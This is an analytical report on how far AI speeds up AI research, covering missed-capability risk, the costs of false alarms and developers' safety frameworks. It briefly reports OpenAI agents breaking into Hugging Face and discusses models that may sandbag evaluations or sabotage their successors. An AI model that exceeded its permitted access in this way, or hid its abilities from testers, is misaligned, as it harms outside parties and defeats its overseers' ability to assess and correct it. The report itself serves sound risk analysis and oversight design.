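1. Capability depends on both training computing and better algorithms. If training computing keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
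2. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. Cotra gives them equal weight and sets ρ to 0, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, sustaining it takes more labour than reaching it did, so the uplift needed may now be about 10.

The range of 2.5 to 3 in the first step corresponds to algorithms having supplied half to two-thirds of earlier progress. The result is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. Cotra means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

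The second step depends heavily on ρ. The table gives the labour uplift that the production function requires, assuming equal weights and a fixed amount of computing for experiments.

| ρ | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| −0.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 12 |
| −0.5 | 5.8 | 14 | 42 |
| −1 | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |

If AI has more than doubled the speed of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, the ceiling on the speed-up there must be higher than 2. The staff's figure of 12 doesn't narrow the possibilities further, since it is compatible with a ρ of −0.2 and, if the speed-up was slightly smaller, with a ρ of −0.5. Any faster growth in computing power for experiments would also have reduced the labour needed.

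In July, Kwa used Anthropic's report that its engineers merged eight times as much code as before to estimate how much more productive AI makes researchers. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did nothing to speed up the other half. With ρ at 0, eight times the code then makes a researcher 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. Thinking, writing and running experiments limit the gain, much as a shortage of chips would.

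The estimate stays within a few per cent of 2.8 across most assumptions about how easily code can replace other work, except near the extremes. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, sensible researchers would have produced at most twice as much code, not eight times as much. If code could replace it very easily, they would have moved almost all their time into coding, and a much smaller gain in coding speed would explain the eightfold output. Allowing for AI speeding up routine code more than important code lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7, and Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

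The quality of the code matters more. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, though the margin of error was wide. If the same were true at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be about 4.4-fold and the uplift about 2. Some of the code may also be work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

Kwa then estimates the research speed-up with a rule from Ryan Greenblatt that raises labour to the power 0.55 and computing to the power 0.45. Under this rule, a labour uplift of 2.8 multiplies the pace of research by about 1.8, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of about 3.5. Cotra's requirement is much higher because Cotra counts growth in training computing separately. Under Cotra's first two steps, an uplift of 2.8 would multiply Anthropic's overall pace by only 1.3 to 1.5. *My picture of the present in AI*,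 a forum post from earlier in 2026, similarly estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering multiplied the overall pace of AI progress by only about 1.15.

AI can therefore make research labour much more productive while speeding up research only modestly, which supports the sceptics' view that chips and other unautomated inputs limit much of the gain. But if METR's October estimate is right, the productivity gain had grown large enough to double the pace of research despite these limits.

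### How much harm would a ceiling prevent?

Suppose assessors miss a capability that immediately makes software research four times as fast, and research then gets no faster. Four times is the ceiling when ρ is −0.5. The table compares this case with the uncapped acceleration described earlier, which started at the old pace. It uses the same starting pace and Chan and colleagues' estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find.

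| Doublings of software quality during a lag of | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped acceleration from the old pace | 0.64 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Fourfold jump, staff and chips keep growing as before | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Fourfold jump, no further growth in staff or chips | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Old pace continues | 0.58 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

Over an 18-month lag, the ceiling reduces 11 doublings to 5.4 or fewer. It has much less effect on short lags, where the initial jump matters more than any later acceleration. If staff and chips keep growing as before, the capped research never gets more than about two doublings ahead of the old pace, and half of that lead builds up in the first three months. A developer that believes in a ceiling should therefore worry less about whether a lag lasts one year or two, but still worry about the first few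 months.

The jump can also use up the whole decision window. In the earlier example, a developer and its regulator needed six months to respond, and irreversible harm became likely after two doublings. With a fourfold jump, those doublings take 4.2 months if staff and chips keep growing and 5.6 months if they don't, so the response comes too late even if someone recognises the capability on the first day. With a tenfold increase in labour, which raises the pace by only 2.3 times at this value of ρ, a response that starts on the first day finishes with less than a week to spare.

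If the harm comes after four doublings instead, chips matter a great deal. The developer has 5.6 months to recognise the capability if the numbers of staff and chips keep growing, and about 22 months if they don't. With an average detection delay of 5.1 months, the chance of recognising it too late is 33% in the first case and about 1% in the second.

The supply of chips is unlikely to stay fixed over a year or more. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues add that more capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and they think this loop is already under way at individual companies. The limit set by today's chips would therefore rise during a long detection lag, although some of the extra computing power would only offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

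Chip limits don't stop a flawed model from passing its flaws to the next one, but they slow research, so the flaws reach fewer generations before anyone notices. They also don't make theft less likely. The objection is therefore a good reason to give less weight to the risk of runaway progress when judging a missed capability, but not to the risk of theft.

### Which measurements would settle it?

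In Cunningham and colleagues' ideal experiment, companies would give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra computing power and compare their progress. That is expensive, so they suggest using AI agents as the extra labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The survey would help show how much each input matters now, but it couldn't reveal a ceiling on output. With equal weights, doubling the labour multiplies output by 1.41 when ρ is 0 and by 1.33 when ρ is −1, and no manager could judge that difference reliably. With 100 times the labour, the figures are 10 and 2. An experiment therefore has to increase labour enormously, which AI agents make possible for the first time.

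Companies could also publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending to run AI agents. They cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Several years of such figures would replace the fixed ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to assume.

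In Tadepalli's model, knowing how fast AI is getting cheaper to run at a given level of performance would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The estimates he draws on for this rate range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and most measure the cost of training models instead of running them.

None of these figures would show directly whether experiments have to grow with the models. To find out, a company could record the size of the experiments behind each improvement it adopts and check whether the gains held up in the next full training run. If experiments at a thousandth of full scale keep predicting those gains as models grow, the case that computing power puts a low ceiling on acceleration becomes much weaker. If researchers increasingly have to repeat experiments at close to full size, a missed capability is more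 likely to give its developer a single jump in research speed than a runaway acceleration.

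## What should follow in practice, and what do false alarms cost?

A developer that suspects its tests have missed a capability can run more tests, monitor the model more closely, pause some of its work or stop development altogether. Some of these responses are far more burdensome than others, so no single weight on misses can be right for all of them.

### What caution can cost

Chan and colleagues point out that an intelligence explosion could bring forward medical cures and other technologies by years or decades. Delaying these benefits is the most serious irreversible harm from caution, because some people would die waiting for treatment. But precautions cause delays on this scale only when the alarm is correct. In a false alarm, the model can't do the research its assessors feared, so restricting it loses only the smaller amount of help it could have given. The larger loss therefore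 reduces the net harm that precautions prevent (*M*) rather than adding to the cost of a false alarm (*F*). A long halt is different because it also stops ordinary progress.

Safety research can suffer too, since much of it needs the newest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that tightening the security of its research systems, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI limited the harm to safety research by moving that work to the newly secured systems first. Researchers can usually resume delayed safety work, but the delay does permanent harm if a dangerous model arrives before they finish.

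A company that loses ground to less careful rivals may also never regain it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Catching up gets harder if research accelerates. With the feedback loop described earlier, a company that automates its research three months before a rival is 0.6 doublings of software quality ahead when the rival does the same, and 1.3 doublings ahead nine months later.

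People may stop believing repeated warnings. In June, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing AI development, and Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported the reactions. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and saw "zero chance" of a slowdown. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, accused the big AI companies of jumping on a "hype train". Some people suspected a business motive because Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares days earlier. If a public warning meets this much distrust before anyone has shown it to be wrong, warnings that prove false will meet more. Suppose each false alarm makes people 5% less likely to act on the next. After ten false alarms, they would be only 60% as likely to act as they were at the start. A company can rebuild its credibility,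 but perhaps not before the next real warning, and private notices put less of that credibility at risk.

Governments could also abuse powers created to deal with alarms. Chan and colleagues give the example of badly designed rules that let a government slow research at every company except one it favours. Repealing the rules later wouldn't easily undo the lead that company had gained. Most of this risk comes from creating the power, so it exists even if no alarm ever sounds.

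### Matching the response to the probability

If a response costs the same whether or not the model has the capability, the developer should act when the probability of the capability exceeds the cost of the response divided by the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a missed capability would cause a loss equivalent to 20 months of the developer's normal research. Extra tests, a month of closer monitoring and a private notice to a regulator would together take the equivalent of 0.02 months and prevent a tenth of that loss, or 2 months. The developer should take these steps if the probability that it has missed the capability is above 0.02/2, or 1%.

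A six-month halt counts as eight months of delay, six for the halt itself and two for ground lost to rivals. It prevents 80% of the loss, equivalent to 16 months, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 8/16, or 50%. The table also includes a two-week pause in research, which counts as half a month of delay and prevents a quarter of the loss, and shows how the thresholds change with the size of the loss.

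| Response | Loss of 2 | Loss of 20 | Loss of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra tests, monitoring and private notice | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two-week pause | Never worthwhile | 10% | 1% |
| Six-month halt | Never worthwhile | 50% | 5% |

People who disagree by a factor of ten about how bad a miss would be can still agree on the less burdensome step. At a suspicion of 15%, for example, that step is worthwhile in every column. Only a loss far above 20 would justify a halt at that level, and nobody can measure that loss well.

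Extra testing also changes the case for a halt. If the tests already prevent 2 of the 16 units of harm that a halt would prevent, the halt prevents only 14 more, and is justified only if the probability that the model has the capability is at least 57%. But the tests may also provide the evidence that justifies a stronger response. Suppose a test detects the capability 60% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it is absent. One positive result raises the probability from 10% to 40%, and a second, independent one raises it to 80%. A developer could therefore start with tests, pause for two weeks after the first positive result, and halt only after the second.

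Even steps that slow research only slightly can cause a large delay if nobody ends them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the AI work it monitors. If that work takes up 30% of a company's research computing, monitoring takes another 6%. If labour and computing are equally important and fairly easy to substitute for each other, that slows research by about 3%. A month of monitoring then delays research by about 0.03 months, and a year delays it by about 0.36 months.

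### Alert levels and safety margins

Developers can build the extra weight given to missed capability into their procedures, so that they don't have to argue about it each time a result is borderline. One way is to set an alarm below the dangerous level. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) places "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, so that staff can prepare before a model reaches them. This starts the response earlier, but it doesn't make the tests more sensitive.

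The gap between the alert threshold and the dangerous level has to be large enough to cover the time between tests and the time needed to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can handle tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a working month, and that the developer tests every three months and needs two months to respond. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, it grows 2.6-fold in those five months, so the alert should be set at about 60 hours. With six months between tests, it should be set at about 34 hours, not far above the 27 hours that the best public models already reach.

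Anthropic used to specify a sixfold buffer between its models and its thresholds, measured in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). It dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was too immature to support a precise buffer. A fixed buffer also gives less warning as progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, effective compute grows 81-fold a year instead of ninefold. A sixfold buffer would then last about five months, down from almost ten. Google DeepMind's approach is more flexible, since it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress makes its buffer too small.

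Stronger elicitation shortens the early part of the detection lag and makes a miss less likely. For its threshold tests, OpenAI uses the best available scaffolding and versions of its models that almost never refuse. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI's rules call for better elicitation or a conservative upper estimate of its ability. A developer could make a similarly conservative estimate for every model by assuming it can do tasks twice as long as its measured limit. At the current rate, that margin would cover 3.6 months of later improvement but cause more false alarms.

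Google DeepMind assumes that outsiders may try harder than its testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, except in AI research. There it doesn't expect anyone to put in much more effort than it does itself, so it may also judge models by how much they have sped up its own work. This is reasonable evidence, but it is available only after the speedup has happened, and the company's own engineers may build better scaffolding after the assessment.

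### When and how often to test

Testing a model before staff use it reduces the harm done during the lag, because the model can't contribute to research until the results are in. It doesn't make the test more accurate. The direct loss of work is modest. If a new model makes staff 20% faster than the old one, a two-week wait loses just under three days of work, since staff can keep using the old model.

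OpenAI did something similar with Astra. According to OpenAI, the model had to pass alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, and then went through a period of restricted use before most staff could use it as a coding agent. These tests could catch a model that might sabotage its successors, but they would do little to reveal that a well-behaved model was unexpectedly good at research.

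Frequent re-testing limits how long a capability can go unnoticed, but how frequent it must be depends on the decision window. In the worst case worked out earlier, the developer had 1.9 months to recognise the capability. If the capability is equally likely to appear at any time between tests, and each test is perfect, the developer would recognise it too late 68% of the time with tests every six months, 37% of the time with tests every three months, and never with monthly tests.

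However, perfect tests take time to build and run. Anthropic moved from a three-month to a six-month limit in 2024, after finding that the shorter one forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. Whether this was a good trade depends on why quick tests fail. If each test gave an independent chance of detection, a monthly test that catches the capability 60% of the time would be late only about 18% of the time, which is better than a perfect test every three months. But if the quick tests all miss the same capabilities, 40% of capabilities go unnoticed no matter how often the company tests.

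The best schedule probably combines frequent automated checks with occasional longer studies. OpenAI's framework distinguishes the two, although it ties most testing to new deployments rather than to a calendar. The 2024 version of Anthropic's framework required a full assessment whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. In the ninefold example, that rule would require an assessment every seven and a half months at the normal pace and about every four months at the doubled pace, so testing would automatically become more frequent as progress sped up.

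### Agreeing on the response in advance

Agreeing on a response in advance saves the time that managers would otherwise spend deciding what to do, though it doesn't help anyone notice a capability sooner. OpenAI now has such a rule for its monitoring system, which starts with automated checks that take little compute and passes suspicious activity to more thorough ones. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the report is false. This rule gives heavy weight to a miss, and it is practical because briefly pausing one activity does very little harm.

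A vague trigger wastes much of that advantage. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, outside experts disagreed about whether the model involved had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. One suggested the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident didn't qualify, OpenAI "needs to say much more" about how the threshold works.

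OpenAI acted more decisively on Astra two weeks later. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security requirements because it could not rule out a Critical hacking ability. It did not wait until the capability was more likely than not, and it let compliant work continue. Four weeks later, it confirmed that Astra was Critical. This is a good example to follow for AI research capability, although that would be harder to measure because a tester can check whether a hacking attack worked much faster than whether a research idea was good.

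### What the company frameworks require

The three leading developers' frameworks differ most in what they require once a model can automate AI research. The table uses the versions Anthropic published in July 2026, OpenAI in April 2025 and Google DeepMind in April 2026. Security levels 3 and 4 are from the research organisation RAND's scale, on which higher levels protect a model's weights against stronger attackers.

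| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for AI research | None | Model is worth a good mid-career engineer to every researcher | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |
| Response | – | High-standard security | Security level 3 and a safety case |
| Upper threshold | AI could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or has plausibly caused progress to double in pace | Fully automated AI research | AI can replace any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
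| Response | Ambitious security research, central logs of AI development, alignment tests and a published risk report | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Security level 4 and a safety case |
| Must development stop? | Only in some competitive situations | Yes | Not if security is adequate |

A safety case is a structured argument that a company has reduced a risk to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind requires one before it releases such a model or uses it internally for high-risk work, which includes automating AI research. Flynn, King and Dragan explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that the company extended this requirement to large internal deployments because these can be dangerous too. But the framework schedules the full assessment of a new model before its first external release. Although the company also tests at other stages, a model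 could be doing research internally before anyone had established that it needed a safety case.

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite replaced this with narrower promises. Anthropic will delay development if it clearly leads its competitors and can't make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every relevant competitor has strong protections and its own are worse. In other situations it would "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell which situation it is in, so these promises may rarely apply.

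Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater research or misalignment risks than those it has already analysed publicly. This limits how long Anthropic can keep a finding to itself, but it doesn't help with a missed capability, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic makes the finding.

OpenAI's rule is the strictest on paper. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks, although it has since decided to revise it. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the company has never defined the protections that would end a Critical halt, and that self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside organisation evaluated for GPT-5.5. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly finds that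 Google's framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

None of the frameworks states how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, or how likely a capability must be before the company acts. OpenAI wants tests with "high precision and high recall", meaning few false alarms and few misses, but doesn't say which matters more when a test can't have both. It also asks its safety advisers to recommend measures that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. Google DeepMind aims for measures in proportion to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation", and recommends level 4 security even though it could greatly hinder innovation.

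The wording of the thresholds implies some weighting of missed capability against false alarms. Anthropic's threshold covers a doubling that the company only expects, so it can act before it has proof. Google DeepMind has a threshold for stealthy models that applies when the company "cannot rule out" that a model could seriously undermine human control. Its AI research thresholds lack this wording and apply when AI has accelerated progress or can replace a team.

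In July, Anthropic narrowed its threshold to exclude a model that makes research dramatically faster than it would be without the model, if overall progress is still steady or slowing. The threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and the change prevents false alarms about it. But a thief could use such a model to speed up research elsewhere, so the threshold now misses a case where stronger security would be worthwhile.

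All three frameworks also take competition into account. OpenAI may relax its protections if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI announces the change, and it stays more careful than the rival. Google DeepMind may accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what others apply to similar models. The companies therefore already consider one potential harm of false alarms, the risk of falling behind rivals, though none of them quantifies it.

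### Proposals for governments

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies that automate AI research to send standard reports to them and to outside auditors. The reports could cover how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how companies decide to expand internal use, and any incidents involving internal models. A monthly report could have shortened the public delay in the Anthropic case. It would help even when a company had misjudged its own model, as long as it included the measurements and not just the company's conclusion.

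Standard measures can mislead, however. Companies may improve the numbers they have to report without changing anything else, and METR found Anthropic's private evidence ambiguous even with staff there to explain it. Detailed reports would also attract spies. Chan and colleagues suggest concentrating the strictest requirements on companies at the frontier or above some capability threshold, which would spare smaller companies most of the cost.

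They also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside some AI companies, as American regulators do with nuclear plants and banks. An auditor on site every day could notice a change without waiting for the next report. It would be hard to find enough auditors, though. METR's single assessment of Anthropic took a small team eleven weeks, and continuous supervision of several companies would take far more work. Auditors who work closely with a company for years may also come to share its outlook, and rotating them would lose some of their knowledge of its systems. Chan and colleagues propose public funding for outside measurement, which would ease the shortage and make evaluators less dependent on the companies.

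They also propose independent testing before internal use, so that a company's mistaken assessment would not be the only check. Outside evaluators already complain that they have too little time with new models. If a government required them to approve every internal version, they would either delay much harmless work or approve models after a superficial look. The requirement would work better if it applied only to models clearly stronger than any the evaluators had already tested.

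As a stronger measure, Chan and colleagues recommend that governments, AI companies and data centre operators prepare ways to pause particular AI research workloads. This is less disruptive than stopping a company altogether, and OpenAI's August response shows that it is technically possible, since the company reviewed its paused workloads one at a time before restarting them. Pausing particular workloads is harder for an outsider, because a data centre operator may not be able to tell an automated research project from a customer's other computing, and a company could move the work to another model or site.

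The power to pause workloads is also the most open to the favouritism that Chan and colleagues warn about. A government could reduce that danger by publishing the trigger in advance, applying it to every company and making each pause expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it. But each step required before a pause delays it, and some decision windows last only a few weeks. The government could therefore start short pauses quickly and have them reviewed afterwards, but require approval before long ones.

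The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has started a project on how to oversee models capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to distinguish such self-improvement from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Checking how a company has set up its AI could help when a capability has been missed, because it doesn't require knowing how good the model is. For example, a rule might apply whenever a model can start training runs or change its successor's training data without a person's approval.

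That line is difficult to draw in practice. AI already does much of the routine work at the leading companies, so a broad definition would apply to all of them. Giansiracusa regards AI-written code as ordinary help rather than a great leap. A company could easily avoid a narrow definition by having an employee approve every training run without reading the proposal. Its research would then count as supervised although nobody was checking it.
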